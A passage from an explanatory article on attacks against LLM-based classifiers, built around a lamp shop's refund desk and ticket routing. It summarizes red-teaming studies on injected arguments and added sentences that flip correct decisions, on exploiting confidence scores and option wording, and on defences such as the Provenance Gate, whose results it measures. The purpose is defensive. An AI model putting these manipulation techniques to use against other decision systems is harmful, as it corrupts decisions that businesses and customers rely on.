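A letter to the refund desk is closer to these cases than to an email hidden in a long list of search results, because the customer writes the whole letter. Adding the shop's own order record to the state would reduce the customer's share of the text and give Jev relevant evidence. Padding the state with irrelevant text would be a poor substitute. Tom's Hardware reports that padding lowers Jev's accuracy, and Wu and Lim's comparison doesn't show that reducing the customer's share would protect the decision.

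### Why another test found far more successes

*JevBreak* (Birur, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) reports that attackers got the wrong answer they wanted in 31.6% to 99.4% of attempts, depending on which of seven decision models they attacked. The two studies differ in most of the factors that affect this rate.

| | Wu and Lim | Birur and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Jev 1.13.0 | seven, including Jev 1.13 and 1.14 |
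| Task | choose an agent's next action | classify or assess a record, in 16 tasks |
| Options | three in the main tests | two to nine |
| What the attacker can change | one slot in a tool result | one field, by adding text to it |
| What the attacker sees | probabilities, in the adaptive test only | the answer and the probabilities |
| Limit on attempts | 24 after the original attack | 256 queries |
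| Attacker's aim | one harmful tool per case | each wrong answer in turn |
| Success | the target in at least three of five new calls | the target, confirmed by a new call |

The difference in tasks probably explains much of the gap. Wu and Lim's agent has a user request that the attacker can't change, and that request largely determines the right action. When a model decides which department should handle a complaint, the complaint is the evidence. Birur and colleagues chose tasks in which the decision rests on one clear text field, and their attacker writes in that field, so in effect the attacker controls a larger share of the evidence that matters.

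The studies also gave attackers different access and allowed different kinds of text. The median successful attack in *JevBreak* took between 17 and 72 queries, depending on the model, so for some models most successes needed more attempts than Wu and Lim allowed. More attempts alone would probably not have closed the gap between the studies' results, though, because Wu and Lim's search levelled off after about 12.

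Wu and Lim's rule for counting a success is stricter, but this seems to matter less. Jev's average probabilities for each case were almost identical across three runs of the original attacks, so a target chosen in one call will usually be chosen in most of five. Both studies' success rates exclude decisions that the model already got wrong without the attack, which would have inflated them.

The low rate therefore shouldn't reassure someone who uses Jev to sort complaints, and the high range is not an estimate for an agent with a clear request from its user. The refund desk is closer to the tasks in *JevBreak*, because the person requesting the refund also writes the evidence.

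### What the probabilities are good for, and to whom

TypeSafe's case for automation depends on *calibration*, meaning that answers given with a probability of 0.9 should be right about 90% of the time. Islam (2026), in *Jev calibration, tested on 1,232 banking support messages*, checked this for the software company Verne, using messages in 77 categories. Answers given at 1.0 were right 97.5% of the time, but answers between 0.6 and 0.7 were right only 44% of the time. On this task, answers with a higher probability were more likely to be right, but the probabilities in the middle of the scale were far too high.

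Islam reduced the error in these probabilities by a third by adjusting the temperature on 50 labelled messages. In the earlier example, a temperature of 2 would change the probabilities from 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 to 0.51, 0.31 and 0.19. "Refund" still comes first, because adjusting the temperature never changes which answer is most probable, but it can change whether that answer passes the threshold for going through without review.

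Calibration also describes an average over the kind of messages in the test, and an attacker's messages aren't typical of those. In Wu and Lim's study, sending every answer with a confidence below 0.7 to a person would have caught all but one of the 18 successful cases. But Birur and colleagues found that confidence thresholds did not reliably stop their attacks, so a shop would have to test its threshold with hostile letters as well as ordinary ones.

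The probabilities can also help the attacker. If Jev chooses among three actions, the name of the chosen action carries at most log₂ 3 bits, or about 1.6. Jev reports probabilities in steps of 0.01, and 100 steps can be divided among three options in 5,151 ways, so the probabilities can carry up to 12.3 bits per response. In 488 of the 510 cases, Jev never picked the target in the final runs, so an attacker who saw only its choices would have learned little. With the probabilities, the search found an improvement of at least 0.01 in 59.8% of cases.

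The refund desk should keep these scores inside its own software, since it has no reason to show them to customers. But anyone with access to the same model can still get scores by trying out attacks on their own account, and Islam's entire test cost less than ten cents. The attacker would have to guess the shop's question and options, which makes these trials less accurate but not useless. Wu and Lim leave open whether applications should hide, round or ration the scores.

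### Form and choice

Write A for the list of options, with t and u for trusted and untrusted input as before. A closed answer set guarantees that

D(t,u) ∈ A for all t and u

Restricting the model to a list of answers does not guarantee non-interference, D(t,u) = D(t,u′). The answer will always be on the list, but the letter's contents can still determine which answer it is.

The guarantee about form is still useful because it limits the worst outcome to the worst option on the list. In every one of Wu and Lim's cases, the tool the attacker wanted was among the available actions. If ordinary code had drawn up the list from the user's request and left that tool out, the model could not have chosen it. An assistant that has to summarise an email doesn't need an option for transferring money. The refund desk can likewise use Jev only to identify what the customer wants, and leave the amount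 and the payee to code.

The list needs protection too. *One Word Opens the Gate* (Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and Pedram, 2026) found that attackers can exploit the wording of the options, so the shop should keep the names and descriptions where neither customers nor outside tools can change them.

For some decisions, the list of allowed answers has to include the one an attacker wants. A checker that approves or blocks payments must be able to answer "approve", so an attacker only needs to manipulate it into choosing that option.

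## Deciding again without the text of outsiders

A fixed list of answers doesn't stop outsiders from influencing which one the model chooses. *Same Facts, Different Decision* (Wang, Chi and Jiang, 2026) therefore proposes a defence that restricts whose text the model reads instead of the format of its answer. The defence, called *Provenance Gate*, runs the model again on the same question without the outsiders' text and uses the new answer.

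Suppose the lamp shop runs a public help forum. Staff write up each complaint as a ticket, and anyone can comment. Jev reads each ticket and its comments, then sends the ticket to product safety if there is a fire risk and to ordinary support otherwise. One ticket is for a complaint that a lamp's plug gets too hot to touch, so it belongs with product safety.

### Which changes are legitimate

Wang and colleagues call the original ticket the *record*. Entries added later are *authorised* if they come from a source that may supply or correct facts, such as a member of staff. The question fixes a rule R, here the test for fire risk, while the record and the authorised entries supply the facts F. The correct decision is

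D* = R(F)

A change of decision is legitimate only if an authorised change of facts caused it, and any other change is a manipulation. For example, a ticket about a hot plug may move to ordinary support if staff add that the customer meant the bulb, but not because a stranger argued that hot plugs are normal.

The stranger's comment changes neither R nor F, so D* stays the same. This relies on *invariance*, the principle of rational choice that two descriptions of the same problem should lead to the same decision. If the model was right before it read the comment, any different decision afterwards must be wrong, so researchers can count it as an error without judging it on its merits.

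The argument only works if the first decision was correct and the question has a single right answer. A comment without new facts can still help if the model overlooked a sentence in the ticket. And if "fire risk" has two reasonable readings, a comment may just lead the model to switch to the other one.

The definition depends on who caused a change, not on whether they told the truth. A change can therefore count as "legitimate" when it results from a false statement by staff, and as "manipulation" when it results from a stranger's true correction.

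### The LEVER experiment

Wang and colleagues built an attack called LEVER to find out whether comments without new facts can change correct decisions. Its comments reinterpret facts in the record, add a step of reasoning, dispute how the question's test applies, or argue that a wrong answer has better support. The attacker can add up to ten short comments, which the application labels as external, but can't change the record, the question or the labels. It can also query the model up to 100 times per case and see the probabilities.

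A separate language model, which doesn't know the correct answer, discards any comment that adds a fact, contradicts the record, dictates an answer or claims authority. Another model that took no part in the attack then checks the successful comments again.

The researchers took 100 cases from each of three public benchmarks. Jev answered 220 of the 300 correctly but got four of these wrong when the attack began, so the attack ran on the other 216. A changed decision counted only if it passed the boundary by a clear margin.

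| Benchmark | Task | Correct decisions attacked | Changed | Changed and passed the second check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | yes/no questions about a passage | 91 | 20 (22.0%) | 16 (17.6%) |
| MuSR | choices based on a long story | 67 | 44 (65.7%) | 40 (59.7%) |
| SST-5 | rating the sentiment of a review | 58 | 11 (19.0%) | 9 (15.5%) |
| Total | | 216 | 75 (34.7%) | 65 (30.1%) |

Random variation explains little of this. Asking Jev again without any comments changed only 1.4% of its decisions, and 72 of the 75 successful attacks worked in all five further queries. MuSR was by far the easiest target, probably because its questions are more open to interpretation.

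Five open models did worse than Jev. On the cases that each open model and Jev both decided correctly, LEVER changed 47% to 67% of the open models' decisions and 15% to 31% of Jev's. The figure was 48% for kev-4B, the open model that Ghadamyari and Habibi used to filter retrieved pages. Jev was the only hosted model in the test, but a second commercial service now exists. Abnormal's *Classifying Emails with Jev and the OpenAI Decisions API* compares the two on synthetic emails.

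The 34.7% may understate what a capable attacker could do. LEVER used a 12-billion-parameter model to write its comments. In a test on 59 cases, a stronger writer raised the share of successful attacks that passed the second check from 34% to 58%.

Wang and colleagues contrast their result with Wu and Lim's 1.8% for injected instructions. But *Hidden Risks of Jev* (2026) reports that one kind of injection succeeded in 96.5% of cases when Jev was routing support requests, so the lamp shop should expect both instructions and arguments.

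### New facts and wrong decisions

*JevOut* (Xu, Song and colleagues, 2026), LEVER's closest rival, adds background sentences to the record itself without labelling them as outside text. These sentences may contain new facts as long as the right answer stays the same. The attack changed 61.4% of 508 correct Jev decisions across seven datasets.

When Wang and colleagues ran JevOut on their own three benchmarks, it changed 125 of 221 correct decisions, or 56.6%. The added text contained new facts in 99 of these cases. Only 24 passed the full check, so JevOut's success rate by this stricter measure was 10.9%, compared with 30.1% for LEVER.

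This comparison doesn't show that LEVER is the stronger attack, because JevOut wasn't designed to avoid new facts. It also doesn't show that JevOut's other changes were correct. For example, someone could add to the ticket that the customer ordered the lamp by phone, which is a new fact but has nothing to do with fire risk. If the model then sent the ticket to the wrong team, the stricter measure wouldn't count that error.

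Xu and colleagues had three people judge 250 successful attacks on four models. For 91.6% of the attacks, at least two of the three considered the added text natural, found that it left the correct answer unchanged, and saw no decisive evidence for a different one. This suggests that most of JevOut's successes were real errors by the models.

The annotators in the LEVER study, by contrast, hardly agreed on whether the added text would change the correct decision. Their agreement was 0.08, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and rose only to 0.14 after clearer instructions. Their agreement on whether the text added a fact was much higher, at 0.78. Both annotators flagged a new fact in 17 of 30 JevOut successes and in none of the 30 LEVER successes. The number of new facts is therefore fairly reliable, but the number of wrong decisions that JevOut caused remains uncertain.

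All of JevOut's changes are still manipulations under the definition above, since no authorised source caused them. Excluding new facts only makes it easier to prove that the new decision is wrong.

### The Provenance Gate step by step

The record is s, the authorised entries are A, and the unauthorised entries are U. M(s) is the model's decision from the record alone, and M(s, A, U) is its decision from all three. The application has normally made both queries before the gate runs.

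1. The gate removes U and asks the same question again, which gives the trusted decision M(s, A). If there are no authorised entries, this is the same as M(s), and the gate needs no new query.
2. In the same query, it asks whether any remaining entry changes the rule and not just the facts.
3. If the trusted answer lies exactly on the boundary between two decisions, the gate sends the case to a person.
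4. If M(s, A) differs from M(s), the gate accepts the change only if the model answers "no" to the question about the rule with a probability of at least 0.5. Otherwise, a person decides.
5. In all other cases, the gate returns M(s, A). If M(s, A, U) is different, it also reports that outside text would have changed the decision.

For the ticket about the hot plug, M(s) is "product safety". If comments change the decision to ordinary support, the gate still returns "product safety" and reports the attempt.

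A gate would use fewer queries if it made the extra one only when the decision seemed to have changed, but it would miss cases where outside comments prevent a change. Suppose a ticket starts out in ordinary support, staff then add that the plug has scorch marks, and outside comments lead the model to treat the marks as unimportant. The decision stays "ordinary support", so this gate would not make the extra query. The Provenance Gate queries the model again without the comments and gets "product safety".

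The answer that includes outside text affects only the report, not the result. Apart from producing the report and sending some cases to a person, the gate makes the same decisions as a system that deletes the outsiders' text before asking the model.

### Why outside text can't change the result

The gate's result depends on M(s), on M(s, A) and on the answer to the question about the rule, which the model also gives from s and A alone. None of these contains U. If G is the gate's result, then

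G(s, A, U) = G(s, A, U′) for all U and U′

The gate provides non-interference between the unauthorised entries and the decision because it uses nothing from those entries, not even a yes-or-no answer.

The method resembles *secure multi-execution*, which *Transparent IFC Enforcement* (2020) credits to Devriese and Piessens. To protect secrets, a computer runs a program twice, once with only public data and once with all the data. *Multi-Execution Lattices Fast and Slow* (2021) explains that the public output comes from the first run, so it can't depend on the secrets. The gate applies the same idea to trust instead of secrecy. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* describes Siddiqui and colleagues' related method for language models, which identifies the messages that influenced a response and generates the response again from those messages alone.

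One of the proof's two assumptions is that the model always gives the same answer to the same input, which is only approximately true of Jev. Random variation doesn't let an outsider choose the answer, but if every new comment triggered a fresh query about a borderline ticket, someone could keep commenting until the answer happened to change. The shop can prevent this by storing the trusted answer and reusing it until an authorised entry arrives.

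The other assumption is that only the application assigns the labels, and that it assigns them correctly. Correct labelling gets harder when one decision feeds into another, as in some of the applications that *Nudge the Judge* (2026) examines. Suppose Jev rates how urgent a comment is and the shop saves the rating in the ticket. The rating now looks like part of the record, although an outsider influenced it. The application would have to give the rating the same label as the comment, much as CaMeL keeps track of each value's sources.

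### Defences that read the comments

Wang and colleagues compared the gate with defences that leave the comments in the model's input. They first replayed the 75 successful attacks on Jev, then ran LEVER again on about 60 cases so it could adapt to each defence. The last column gives the number of successful attacks without and with the defence.

| Defence | Replayed attacks blocked | Successes under adaptive attack |
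|---|---|---|
| Tell the model not to let comments change its answer | 41 of 75 (55%) | 20 without, 14 with |
| Put markers around the comments | 43 of 75 (57%) | 20 without, 14 with |
| Replace every space in the comments with a marker | 37 of 75 (49%) | 21 without, 16 with |
| Repeat the task after the comments | 31 of 75 (41%) | 21 without, 13 with |
| Send low-confidence answers to a person | 48 of 75 (64%) | 21 without, 13 with |
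| Discard comments that seem to change the rule | 49 of 75 (65%) | 21 without, 8 with |
| Provenance Gate | 75 of 75 (100%) | not run |

Most of these defences looked about twice as good under replay as under adaptive attack. *FlipJev* (2026) notes more generally that testing with a fixed set of known attacks measures only resistance to known strategies. The small differences in the last column mean little because the researchers attacked each defence only once.

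The first four defences, which rely on wording or formatting, did even worse on the five open models. None blocked more than 52% of the replayed attacks on any of these models. On the model strands-decider, the instruction not to let comments change the answer blocked only two of 57. Sending low-confidence answers to a person worked better on Jev, but it also escalated 26% of correct decisions when there was no attack.

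The researchers didn't run an adaptive attack on the gate because the proof already covers every possible comment. Testing a working installation would still be useful, since the proof can't detect a programming error or a wrong label.

Some defences for agents use the same idea less strictly, because an agent often needs details from outside text. *CausalArmor* (Kim, Parmar and colleagues, 2026) leaves out one part of the input at a time to measure how much each part contributes to a planned action. It cleans up an outside text only if that text contributes more than the user's request does. *AttriGuard* (2026) checks whether a tool call depends on outside content more than the user's task justifies. Both let the agent use outside information, so neither can guarantee that the information has no effect on what the agent does.

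### How often authorised updates get through

Wang and colleagues also tested updates from authorised sources, because a gate that blocked every change would be safe but useless. They used 18 records in which an explicit rule determined the right answer. Each record had one authorised change of facts, and there were 42 unauthorised entries in total.

| Model | Unauthorised entries followed, no gate | Authorised updates held or sent to a person | Final accuracy with the gate |
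|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 11.9% | 0% | 96.7% |
| laya | 56.2% | 0% | 95.7% |
| kev-0.8B | 46.2% | 45.5% | 70.3% |
| kev-4B | 7.1% | 0% | 80.0% |
| kev-9B | 0% | 0% | 75.0% |
| strands-decider | 21.6% | 6.2% | 77.4% |

With the gate, no model followed an unauthorised entry. The smallest model, kev-0.8B, often mistook a change of facts for a change of rule, so people had to review nearly half of its legitimate updates.

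Jev's 0% is encouraging, but it comes from only 18 legitimate updates. A gate that held 15% of legitimate updates would still let 18 in a row through about one time in 20. The test's explicit rules probably also made it easier to tell facts from rules than in a MuSR story, where LEVER did best.

The last column includes the models' own errors. The gate returns whatever the model decides from trusted text, even when it is wrong. In the main experiment, Jev got 80 of the 300 cases wrong before anyone had added a comment, and the gate would have returned the same wrong answers. It would also have ignored any outside comment that pointed out a mistake.

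### When the trusted text isn't trustworthy

The gate can't remove outside text that has no label. If a JevOut attacker adds a sentence to the record, that sentence is part of s in every query, so the gate returns the manipulated decision. The same happens without a break-in if staff paste a stranger's comment into the ticket.

Sometimes an outsider writes the entire record, such as the customer's letter at the refund desk or the email that the models have to classify in Abnormal's test. A model can't decide these cases without the outsider's text. The gate suits cases where trusted sources can describe the problem and outsiders only comment on it.

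An attacker could also hijack a staff account. The gate would accept a false fact from that account, and the question about the rule would catch only entries that try to change the rule.

GitHub, a platform for sharing code, uses similar isolation for AI agents that work on software projects. GitHub Next's *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering* describes a filter that removes items from untrusted authors before the agent sees them. An item's level of trust depends on its author's role in the project and on whether the project has accepted the contribution. If an attacker takes over a maintainer's account and posts malicious comments, the filter still treats the comments as approved. GitHub Next relies on other safeguards, such as a network firewall and limits on what the agent can output, to reduce the damage.

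The right threshold depends on the job. By default, the filter admits only material with at least approved status in public projects and is off in private ones. GitHub recommends a lower threshold for agents that sort community reports, because they have to read what outsiders write. For spam detection, it suggests letting everything through but reviewing the agent's output before applying it.

### A correct report from a stranger

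Suppose the staff member who wrote the ticket misheard the customer and typed that the lamp's shade gets hot, when it was really the plug. A warm shade is normal for a halogen bulb, so Jev sends the ticket to ordinary support. That would be the right decision if the ticket were accurate, but it is wrong for the actual lamp. Another customer who owns the same lamp comments that the plug overheats.

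| Entry added to the ticket | Jev's decision with all entries | Gate's result |
|---|---|---|
| None | ordinary support | ordinary support |
| A stranger correctly says the plug overheats | product safety | ordinary support, and a report |
| A stranger falsely says the plug overheats | product safety | ordinary support, and a report |
| Staff call the customer and add that the plug overheats | product safety | product safety, if the gate recognises a change of facts |

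The second and third rows must match because the gate never uses the comment, so it blocks true comments as well as false ones. A dangerous lamp stays in the wrong queue until staff act on the report. The delay depends on who reads the reports and how many there are, and an attacker can increase the number of reports by posting more comments.

Wang and colleagues recommend sending such comments through an authorised reviewer. GitHub's filter has this option, so a maintainer can add an approval label to an outsider's report and the agent can then read it. But the reviewer becomes a target, because a comment written to persuade a model may also persuade a person. In the lamp example, calling the customer gives better evidence than the comment does.

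For a possible fire, the shop might prefer to let outsiders push the decision in one direction. If ordinary support counts as 0 and product safety as 1, it could use

result = max(M(s, A), M(s, A, U))

A stranger could then move a ticket to product safety but never take one away from it. The shop would give up non-interference in that direction, and a prankster could flood the safety team with harmless tickets. That may be acceptable when missing a fire risk is far worse than wasting an inspection. It would be a bad rule for refunds, where someone profits from pushing the decision towards payment.

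When staff record the correction, it would be safer to enter only the fact they have checked, for example by choosing "plug" from a fixed list of lamp parts. If they approve the stranger's entire comment, any argument in it becomes authorised text, and the question about the rule is the only remaining safeguard against that argument influencing the decision.
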